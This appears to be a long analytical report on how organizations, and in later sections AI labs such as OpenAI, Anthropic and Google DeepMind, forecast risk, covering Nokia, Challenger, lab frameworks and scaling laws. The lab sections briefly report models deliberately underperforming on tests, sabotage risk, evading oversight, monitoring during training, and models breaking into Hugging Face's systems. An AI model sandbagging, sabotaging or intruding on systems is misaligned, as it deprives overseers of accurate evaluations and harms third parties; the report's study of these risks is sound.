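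If good forecasting depends on individuals, companies need to be able to recognize good forecasters. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a person who correctly predicts an extreme event may be a worse forecaster than one who missed it. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, so they are also more likely to be right when something extreme happens.

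To see how strong this effect can be, suppose an industry's yearly growth averages 0%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each forecaster gets a hint equal to the true growth rate plus random noise with the same standard deviation. Half of the variation in the hints is noise, so the best forecast is half the hint. A careful forecaster who gets a hint of 30% predicts 15%, while an overreacting one predicts 30%.

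| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (square root of the average squared error) | 7.1 points | 10 points |
| Chance of predicting growth above 20% in a year when it reaches 25% | 7% | 69% |
| Share of all years in which the forecast is above 20% | 0.2% | 8% |

Growth exceeds 20% in only about 2% of years. If half the industry's forecasters overreact, then after a year of 25% growth, they will make up about nine in ten of those who predicted a boom. A company that promotes someone for having predicted the boom will therefore usually promote a worse forecaster.

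Denrell and Fang found the pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts. The professional forecasts were quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation that the Wall Street Journal published (Denrell 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). The forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those who made one or two contrarian predictions that came true gained a reputation for wisdom, but most of their forecasts were wrong.

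A post on the trading blog Daily Speculations objects that the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The objection is fair, because three years contain few extreme events and conventional forecasts may do worse in a period that includes a crash. The theoretical argument does not depend on those years, but it does depend on how forecasters differ. If some people get better hints than others, a correct extreme prediction can be a sign of skill, and the only way to tell whether it was skill or luck is to check the rest of the forecaster's record.

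Bad forecasters may still be useful for raising alarms. In the example, about 18% of the overreacting forecaster's boom predictions come true. If the boom were a dangerous jump in a model's ability, an 18% chance would easily justify adding safeguards, since under the costs assumed earlier they are worthwhile above 5%. The careful forecaster could give the same warning without exaggerating by stating the probability of a jump as well as a best guess.

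### Which findings apply to AI labs?

Applying these findings to AI labs requires extrapolation, but they should transfer best to forecasts of a model's test scores, which, like sales forecasts, are frequent and soon checked. Suppose a lab gives an 80% range for a model's score on each of ten unrelated tests. If its ranges are well calibrated, there is an 88% chance that at least seven scores will fall inside them. If the ranges are as poor as the finance executives', the chance is only 3%. Ten forecasts could therefore reveal severe overprecision, as long as the tests are unrelated. In practice, a surprisingly strong model may beat all ten forecasts, just as one stock market crash proved all the executives wrong.

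Overprecision probably carries over to AI labs. It appeared among executives and factory managers predicting familiar quantities, and among the executives it was worst when uncertainty was high. Lab staff predict the abilities of systems that do not exist yet, so there is little reason to expect their ranges to be wide enough. The direction of any bias is harder to infer, because optimism about a model's abilities can mean overestimating its dangers too.

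Durand's finding about market information suggests that labs should look closely at evidence from outside their own plans. For a forecast of hacking ability, that could include records of a model's failed attempts and reports of what attackers have done with earlier models. Cassar and Gibson's results also suggest this, since routine reports helped where the future was hard to predict. But a firm's accounts record what it is trying to forecast, while a lab's tests measure a substitute for it. More tests of the same kind could therefore add redundant information, which raises people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

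Illusion of control should matter most in forecasts about safeguards. A lab designs its own filters and monitors, much as a manufacturer plans its own advertising, and may give too little weight to how attackers will respond. If Durand's result holds for these forecasts, the lab will overestimate how many attacks its safeguards stop and so underestimate the harm from attacks that get through.

The findings about employees and management are much weaker guides to how accurately AI labs forecast risk. In Durand's study, firms with more capable workforces tended to make lower forecasts, which are cautious for sales but reckless for hazards. Firms do well on the British management score if they have clear targets and monitor them closely, whatever the targets are. A lab could therefore score well by tracking release dates and revenue every day while hardly tracking hazards.

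Forecast errors also harm ordinary firms in ways that they may not harm labs. *Heterogeneous Firm Expectations and Misallocation* (Gautier, Hubert and Martin-Baillon, 2025) found that when a French firm underpredicted demand, the return on an extra unit of capital was 5.4% higher than when it forecast accurately, which means the firm had too little equipment for its orders. In the British data, firms that made larger errors in forecasting turnover were less likely to survive until 2022. A lab that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may suffer no such penalty for years, and could grow faster than its competitors because it spends less on precautions.

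Risk-based planning has a related problem. Ittner and Michels report that Nassim Taleb and other critics object that statistical models fail for rare or new events, because past data say little or nothing about their likelihood. This objection matters little for forecasts of next year's earnings, but far more for forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened, where the probabilities have to come from assumptions about attackers, safeguards and the model. A lab could still write down a distribution for these forecasts, which would at least show colleagues which assumptions matter most, but the lab could not count on the 27% improvement.

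Paying for accuracy, the most promising treatment in the American trials, still depends on outcomes arriving soon. The researchers could reward a sales forecast after one quarter, and a lab could do the same for forecasts of test scores or of how many attacks get past a filter in a staged trial. But a lab cannot wait for a catastrophe before paying the person who predicted it, and if it pays every year in which no catastrophe occurs, it will mostly reward people for saying that the risk is low.

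## What happens to a forecast as it moves up the hierarchy?

The comparisons between firms scored each firm's final forecasts. In all but the smallest companies, though, the person who knows most about a problem rarely decides what to do about it. An estimate may start with a tester or a salesperson and pass through a supervisor, a department head and a committee, each of whom can change it, before anyone acts on it.

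Oliva and Watson (2009), in *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts*, sorted the departmental biases at a consumer electronics company into intentional ones, which came from incentives and from who held power, and unintentional ones, which came from gaps in a department's information or procedures. The unintentional biases resemble Cyert and March's local rationality. According to CBS News' *Improve Forecast Accuracy by the Consensus Process*, sales staff at the company, a camera maker given the pseudonym Leitax, had a reason to forecast low, which made the target easier to beat. Finance always forecast that the company would meet its financial targets, because that kept analysts happy. Production distrusted the sales figures and used its own.

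Small biases compound from one level to the next, as they do between departments. If an engineer expects a project to take 12 months and each of three managers trims the estimate by 20%, the chief executive hears that it will take about six. Each manager could defend the cut as a reasonable challenge to a cautious subordinate.

### When planners adjust the numbers

People also change forecasts because they think they know something the forecast leaves out. In companies that make or distribute goods, software usually predicts demand for each product, and planners then alter some figures by hand (called "judgmental adjustment") to allow for unusual events, such as a promotion or the loss of a big customer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with what happened at four such companies. In three, the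 adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts the most, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a bias toward optimism. For example, if the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units, a planner raises this to 1,100 and the company sells 950, the planner has tripled the error from 50 to 150.

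Large adjustments may improve forecasts more than small ones because planners have better reasons for making them. A planner probably needs a definite reason to cut a forecast by half, such as a supermarket canceling its order, but might raise one by 3% on a hunch or to look useful. If so, simply telling planners to make bigger adjustments would not help.

*Against Your Better Judgment* (2007), which draws partly on four detailed case studies, recommends that companies limit adjustments to quantitative forecasts, make managers justify them in writing, and check afterwards whether they helped. A lab could adopt the same rules for when its staff override a test result. If the optimism in these four companies carries over to labs, the least reliable adjustments will be those that make a model look safer than its scores suggest. Some of those adjustments will still be right, for instance when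 a model scored well only because its training data contained the answers, and a written reason would let colleagues check the explanation later.

### Fear at Nokia

Planners can be honestly mistaken, but people also pass on forecasts they do not believe. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, used 76 interviews to study why the phone maker Nokia lost its lead in smartphones. Nokia's share of worldwide smartphone sales fell from half in late 2007 to about a third by 2010, and Microsoft later bought its phone business.

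Nokia's staff knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive responded by making touch screens a priority and raising them at meeting after meeting. The bad forecasts were about Nokia itself, particularly how soon its software would be ready.

Vuori and Huy trace these errors to the company's attention structure. Top managers watched competitors, big customers and investors. Middle managers concentrated on carrying out orders, and their superiors discouraged them from questioning the strategy. As a result, top managers feared Apple, Google and a bad quarter, while middle managers feared top managers and rival units. They described executives who shouted and pounded tables, and reorganizations in which people had to reapply for their jobs.

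Top managers demanded faster work, and middle managers agreed to dates they privately doubted. Some hid poor results from usability tests. One recalled a supervisor telling them to move the data points on a chart to make progress look better. Another said that a unit expecting a delay would keep quiet, hoping another unit would have to admit to one first.

A top manager at Nokia remembered that phones came out one or two years late, but people always said they were one or two months away, so nobody started improvements that would have taken six months. The forecasts did more damage than the size of their errors would suggest, because they made the repairs Nokia most needed look like a waste of time.

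Top managers also chose to believe newer staff who promised quick results rather than long-serving employees, who tended to be less afraid and franker about problems. One software manager reported losing responsibilities after refusing impossible requests, because somebody else always said yes. The top managers had no real expertise in software, so they could not judge a prototype themselves. Vuori and Huy point out that Steve Jobs also frightened people at Apple but knew the technology too well for subordinates to mislead him. Their comparison relies on published accounts of Apple rather than interviews there, but it suggests that fear distorts forecasts most when the boss cannot check them.

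In the hypothetical case of a lost warning, a direct route from the tester to the release meeting made the warning much more likely to get through. But such a route works only if people are willing to report bad news through it. Nokia's software units had direct contact with top managers, both formal and informal, and used it to reassure them.

The interviews took place after Nokia had failed, when interviewees may have found it more comfortable to blame frightening bosses than to admit poor judgment. Vuori and Huy guarded against this by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking their accounts against emails and internal reports from the time. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 Nokia managers. Thirty-seven replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main points, though managers who disagreed may have been less likely to reply. Fear was also not the only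 cause, because many middle managers sincerely thought that the iPhone was a bad phone since it lacked 3G, the fastest mobile connection of the time.

Nokia's board later tried to change how its managers talked to each other. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making*, a later study by the same two researchers, covers the company's move from phones to networks. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) summarizes the research, based on 120 interviews. The board set new norms for dialogue with top managers, had them generate many options instead of defending one, and pushed them to look at data that conflicted with their gut feelings. The researchers credit these changes with helping Nokia find a new strategy, but this doesn't show that its forecasts improved.

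### Two explanations of the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

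Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rank cannot explain all of these differences, since the manufacturer's engineers were about 33 times as optimistic as NASA's. They may have known the engines better or had more reason to trust their own work.

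The shuttle's full record shows that the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 was closer than management's 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two shuttles over that many flights was 39% if the true risk per flight was 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. Feynman spoke to the engineers after the accident, which may have made them more pessimistic, but NASA also had evidence that did not depend on their opinions. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, though NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew.

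Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or may have believed their figure, which would imply "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers and engineers had largely followed NASA's procedures, though she had initially suspected managers of knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, engineers studied the problem, decided that the joint would still hold, and reported an acceptable risk to their superiors. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It requires no deliberate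 concealment, because the people sending reassuring reports up the hierarchy believe them.

Standards can slip a long way like this without anybody making a reckless decision. If reviewers each time accept damage 20% deeper than the worst they accepted before, after five decisions they will accept damage about two and a half times as deep as the original limit.

Much of Feynman's evidence supports Vaughan. On one flight, gas eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

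The rules for the engines' turbine blades loosened in a similar way. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA would allow an engine to operate. After tests revealed cracked blades, reviewers dropped the doubling and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest they had found cracks. They also began to count a blade as failed only if it broke right through. Later experiments produced cracks after 1,150 seconds.

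The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers distort what engineers tell them, the engineers' private estimates of the risk will be higher than the official one, and a confidential conversation could reveal the gap. If the engineers have also grown used to the danger, their private estimates will be low too. Better reporting channels would then achieve little, and somebody would have to compare current practice with the original criteria.

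Failed communication and normalization both seem to have occurred at NASA. The thousandfold gap between engineers' and managers' risk estimates suggests the first, and the years of accepted O-ring damage suggest the second. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. In Vaughan's account, the same engineers had endorsed earlier flights despite the damage, and a worry they could not support with numbers carried little weight in NASA's culture, so suppression alone does not seem to explain the decision.

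Feynman found no such decline in standards in the shuttle's software team, even though it belonged to the same agency and faced the same launch schedule. A separate group tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would, and NASA treated any error found at that stage as very serious. Software is easier to check, since a simulated crash does no damage, but the contrast suggests that how NASA organized its testing mattered as well as its general culture.

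### Better forecasts from biased departments

Leitax improved its forecasts without first making its departments impartial. Before the change, staff exchanged spreadsheets with unexplained variables and passed on other information in hallways, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser*. The company then set up an independent group to run the forecasting process. Oliva and Watson distinguish this from having the group produce the forecast itself. Sales, operations and finance still made their own forecasts, but in a new way:

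1. Each department organized its information according to agreed rules, and the independent group merged everything into a common folder.
2. Each department made its own forecast from that folder.
3. The group combined the forecasts in a weighted average, giving more weight to departments that had been more accurate in the past.

CBS News reports that staff also produced two statistical forecasts, one from the company's own data and one from market data. The heads of sales, production and finance met the independent group every month to agree on a single forecast for the whole company.

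The weights reduced what a department gained from biasing its forecast. In a hypothetical month, sales forecasts 800 cameras, operations 1,000 and finance 1,300. With weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the combined forecast is 1,000. If finance keeps choosing whatever number meets the financial targets, its errors will accumulate and its weight will fall, so it will have less influence on the combined forecast even though it still has a motive for optimism.

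INSEAD Knowledge reports that forecast accuracy rose from 58% to 85% and that inventory fell from $55 million to $23 million. The company went from selling through its stock 12 times a year to 26 times. CBS News reports a bigger improvement in accuracy, from under 50% to nearly 90%. The exact size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but both accounts describe a large one.

Leitax is only one company, however, and it was not compared with a similar company that lacked the new process. Its forecasts may have improved because its market became easier to predict. Leitax also changed several things at once, so the figures cannot show whether the shared information, the weights or the meetings helped most. Departments could still put misleading information into the folder, and Oliva and Watson found that the new system created biases of its own.

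Meetings between departments are not enough to make forecasts accurate. Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2010) note that teams of marketing, production and forecasting staff generally make demand forecasts already. Paul Goodwin and colleagues studied a pharmaceutical company that held regular, highly formal meetings to adjust its statistical forecasts, and found that the added information brought only slight benefits and often made the forecasts worse.

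An AI lab could weight its teams this way only for forecasts it can soon check, such as forecasts of test scores. For any risk forecast, though, it could have its safety, product and research teams record separate estimates from the same evidence before they discuss them. People who gain nothing from an early release could run the process. Managers would at least see how much the teams disagreed, which they can't tell from a single agreed number.

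### The dismissals at OpenAI

Labs' internal disagreements rarely become public, but two did at OpenAI in the fall of 2026. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

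On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that its policies on sensitive information were violated, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job.

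No one disputes that OpenAI dismissed safety staff over how they had handled information, so its confidentiality rules affect what staff can report and to whom. A lab needs some such rules, because details about dangerous abilities or weak safeguards could help an attacker. But if staff cannot tell where the limits are, their safest course is to say less, even to evaluators the lab wants them to help.

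Colleagues may draw that lesson whether or not the dismissals were fair. At Nokia, stories about aggressive executives spread fear among people whom no executive had ever shouted at. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. They were in a good position to know how colleagues felt, but they were also parties to the dispute. Robinson's criticism is relevant because someone who writes a safety report sees how an estimate changes between the first draft and publication. But a person can believe a company's culture is broken and still think its published estimates are right.

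None of this shows whether OpenAI's risk forecasts were accurate or became less so. Finding out would require scoring forecasts from before and after the dismissals against the same kinds of outcome. A lab without public disputes doesn't necessarily have better internal channels than one with them. Nokia's middle managers mostly kept their doubts to themselves, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether employees are quiet because they are afraid to object or because they have no objections.

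A lab could check for distortion by keeping each tester's original estimate alongside the final one. If the final estimates of danger were regularly lower, and later tests showed that the originals had been closer, the lab would know it was losing information as forecasts moved up the hierarchy. If the originals were just as low and just as wrong, protecting dissenters would not be enough, because the testers themselves would have come to accept the danger.

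## How do AI labs make their risk forecasts?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each disclose part of how risk estimates get from testers to the people who act on them. They name the roles and reports involved, but reveal much less about what happens in the meetings.

### OpenAI's chain of decisions

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. For each test they set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best tools available. If they suspect a model is deliberately underperforming, OpenAI wants them to overcome this or assume a cautious upper bound on its ability.

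The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk.

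The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without consulting the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who often recommends delaying launches therefore needs to be reappointed by the people responsible for those launches. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing recommendations that its leaders reject, so outsiders can't tell whether this has ever affected the group's advice. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI may limit sensitive information.

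These rules also make it easier to stop investigating after a low score than after a high one. If no test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may close the matter. The group can still order a deep dive, but it has no particular reason to if a test scores a dangerous model too low. Similarly, in the invented case of the lost warning, nobody investigated a score of 30%.

### What became of the promise to forecast

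In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have time to prepare protections. It gave this job to a dedicated Preparedness team. The 2025 version omits much of this arrangement.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | The Preparedness team | No named team |
| Regular reporting | A monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board | Reports tied to particular releases |
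| When to test | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered release, or earlier if forecasts justify it |
| Action on a forecast | Tighter security if a model is forecast to reach High | Early work on safeguards if a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and extra controls if it is forecast to reach Critical |
| Rehearsing emergencies | Safety drills, recommended at least yearly | "Deprioritized" in favor of continuous testing |

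(Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.)

The 2025 version still depends on forecasts, because Critical models need protection while they are in development. But it doesn't assign anyone to produce them on a schedule. A monthly report reaches the board whether or not anything has gone wrong, so it counters problemistic search in a way that a report before each release does not. OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests because it now releases better models more often. It dropped its public promise of regular forecasts, but its staff may still write them.

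*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over who now does this work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

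In both accounts, different people are responsible for different hazards. This creates a risk of local rationality, in which each specialist judges their own hazard sensibly but misses how the hazards combine. For example, a model that is moderately good at both hacking and acting on its own may worry neither specialist. A manager they share can combine their findings, but only if both specialists report more than a pass or a fail.

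### Reviews that start during training

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company intervened earlier because, in the summer of 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical.

Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires a new kind of monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning to train a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier 2026 model. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The rule still depends on a forecast, because somebody has to judge in advance whether a model will become as capable as Sol.

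In September, OpenAI proposed that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A safety case for continued training has to cover abilities the model does not have yet, while an aircraft's designers can argue from the finished design. OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

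OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

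Internal use is an important step because it gives the model access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages. Before that step, staff test how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Before a public release, they review the alerts that monitors raised while employees were using the model. The later forecast therefore has some evidence from ordinary work, which is closer to the market information that helped Durand's manufacturers than another laboratory test would be.

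### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, but its main risk forecasts appear in risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. A risk report covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. In the February 2026 report, the first under the current policy, Anthropic assessed sabotage by models, automated research, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and novel kinds of those weapons.

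In each assessment, Anthropic estimates both how much risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The two estimates can differ greatly. If five labs sell equally dangerous models, removing one lab's models might reduce the risk very little, even though the five labs' models together pose a serious risk.

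Some of the forecasts are conditional. Anthropic considers catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely review their work. It considers such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring. Conditional forecasts are useful because they show staff what to watch, including, in this case, how much review Anthropic's own employees still do. No test of the model can measure that.

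Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether to go ahead with a model. Before going ahead, they shared their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Both the officer and the trust remain part of the system in 2026.

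Under that version, most employees could also read a summary of the capability findings, and a smaller group received a nearly complete text to raise technical objections. An engineer who has seen a model do something it supposedly cannot do then has a chance to notice the mistake. This works like the tester's direct route in the invented example, except that the forecast goes to the people with the evidence.

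Suppose staff applying Anthropic's doubling test for automated research measure progress at 1.4 times the rate without much help from AI, but expect automation to raise this to 2 times by spring. The model has already crossed the threshold, because the test counts expected progress. This gives Anthropic time to prepare, but no measurement can show that the expectation is wrong until spring. People who want to avoid crossing the threshold can also dispute an expectation more easily than a test score.

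### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) pairs them with early-warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold set low enough to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the critical level and began carrying out a response plan.

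Setting an alert threshold involves forecasting how fast models will improve. Suppose a score of 70 marks the critical level and models gain at most 8 points between rounds of testing. An alert at 62 is then just low enough to trigger before a model reaches 70. If progress doubles to 16 points per round, a model could score 61, trigger no alert, and reach 77 by the next test.

In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. In later versions of this policy, it promises regular testing but sets no fixed interval, so staff can test more often when progress speeds up, but also less often when they are busy.

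The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists three internal councils that might approve a response plan, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but not how they vote or who can overrule them. The September 2025 version requires a safety case review before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends these reviews to large-scale use inside the company.

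### Predicting a large model from small ones

To set a margin like this, a lab has to predict how much better its next model will be. The best-established method uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power that went into training it. The performance measure is usually pretraining loss, which shows how badly the model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). A common form is

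L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. Researchers estimate E, *a* and *b* from small models and then calculate the loss of a large one.

Suppose a lab trains three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and measures losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. The improvements are 0.20 and 0.16, so the second is 80% of the first. The three losses fit the formula with E = 1.5, *a* = 1 and *b* ≈ 0.097.

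| Computing power | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 (measured) | |
| 10 | 2.30 (measured) | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.14 (measured) | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.01 (predicted) | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.91 (predicted) | 0.10 |

Labs also express loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.91 is a perplexity of about 6.8, meaning the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among roughly seven equally likely options.

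Small errors grow when a lab extrapolates this far. If the third measurement had been 2.15 instead of 2.14, the same method would predict a final loss of 1.95, so an error of 0.01 in the measurement would become an error of about 0.04 in the prediction. Real labs train more small models to limit this problem.

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

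An accurate forecast of a model's loss may be little help in predicting how dangerous the model will be, because a smooth improvement in prediction can produce a sudden improvement in a long task. Suppose a cyberattack requires 20 consecutive steps, and the model succeeds at each step independently with the same probability. It completes the attack 12% of the time if that probability is 90%, 36% of the time if it is 95%, and about 82% of the time if it is 99%. An error of a few percentage points in forecasting the success rate per step can therefore cause a large error in forecasting the success rate of the whole attack.

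### The 2026 break in the trend

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less than the last, so a lab that increased its computing power tenfold every year would see its loss fall more slowly each year.

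Scaling laws may still hold despite the acceleration. A scaling law describes what happens when a lab uses more computing power with roughly the same training method, and a better method can change E, *a* or *b*. OpenAI's staff could still have predicted each new model accurately from small models trained in the new way. But predicting a year ahead requires a forecast of research discoveries as well as computing power, so they could not have done it by extending the old trend.

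The faster pace could shorten any safety margin that a lab bases on past progress. If dangerous abilities improved in step with the loss, a margin designed to last a year at the old pace would last less than two months at the new one. They may not, since the record covers only one kind of text, and abilities in hacking or biology could improve differently. A lab would need to measure those abilities directly.

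OpenAI has since proposed that labs use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a shared safety threshold. Perplexity suits this purpose because it can keep falling after a model answers every exam question correctly.

### When tests become saturated

Most direct measurements come from tests of particular tasks, such as finding a software flaw or correcting a laboratory procedure. Composite indices combine many tests into one measure of ability. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic has used such an index to check whether its models are improving faster than before.

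These indices usually give each model an ability, A, and each test a difficulty, D. In a simple version, the model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The formula also shows why saturated evaluations are so uninformative:

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

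Ability rises by two units both between the first two rows and between the last two. The first improvement raises the score by 46 points and the second by less than 2. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 98% by about 1.4 points, so staff could easily miss the second improvement.

An index's harder tests can still distinguish between models after the easier ones are saturated. Once every test is saturated, the index can only give a minimum estimate of a model's ability. An index can also hide uneven abilities. A model that is average overall but exceptional at virology has an ordinary index score, even though its skill at virology matters most for a biological risk forecast.

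As tests saturate, labs have to rely more on slow studies and expert judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it hoped to develop new ways to assess automated research, especially as its current methods became saturated. It also surveys its staff about how much models help them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can consult outside specialists in biology and other fields, and makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence.

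Experts can notice things that no test covers, such as a model that solves every exercise but can't plan a month of research. But their judgment is also the most open to influence from hopes and bargaining. A team that wants to release a model can dispute a colleague's impression more easily than a score of 20% on a well-designed test, especially if the colleague can't put a number on the impression. As tests saturate and labs rely more on judgment, a lab's attention structure therefore probably matters more to the accuracy of its forecasts, though nobody has measured this.

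### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Forecasts for the same model should differ under the two definitions, because smaller disasters are more likely.

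The California law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of such use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are not public, so outsiders cannot score the forecasts in them. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, including forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

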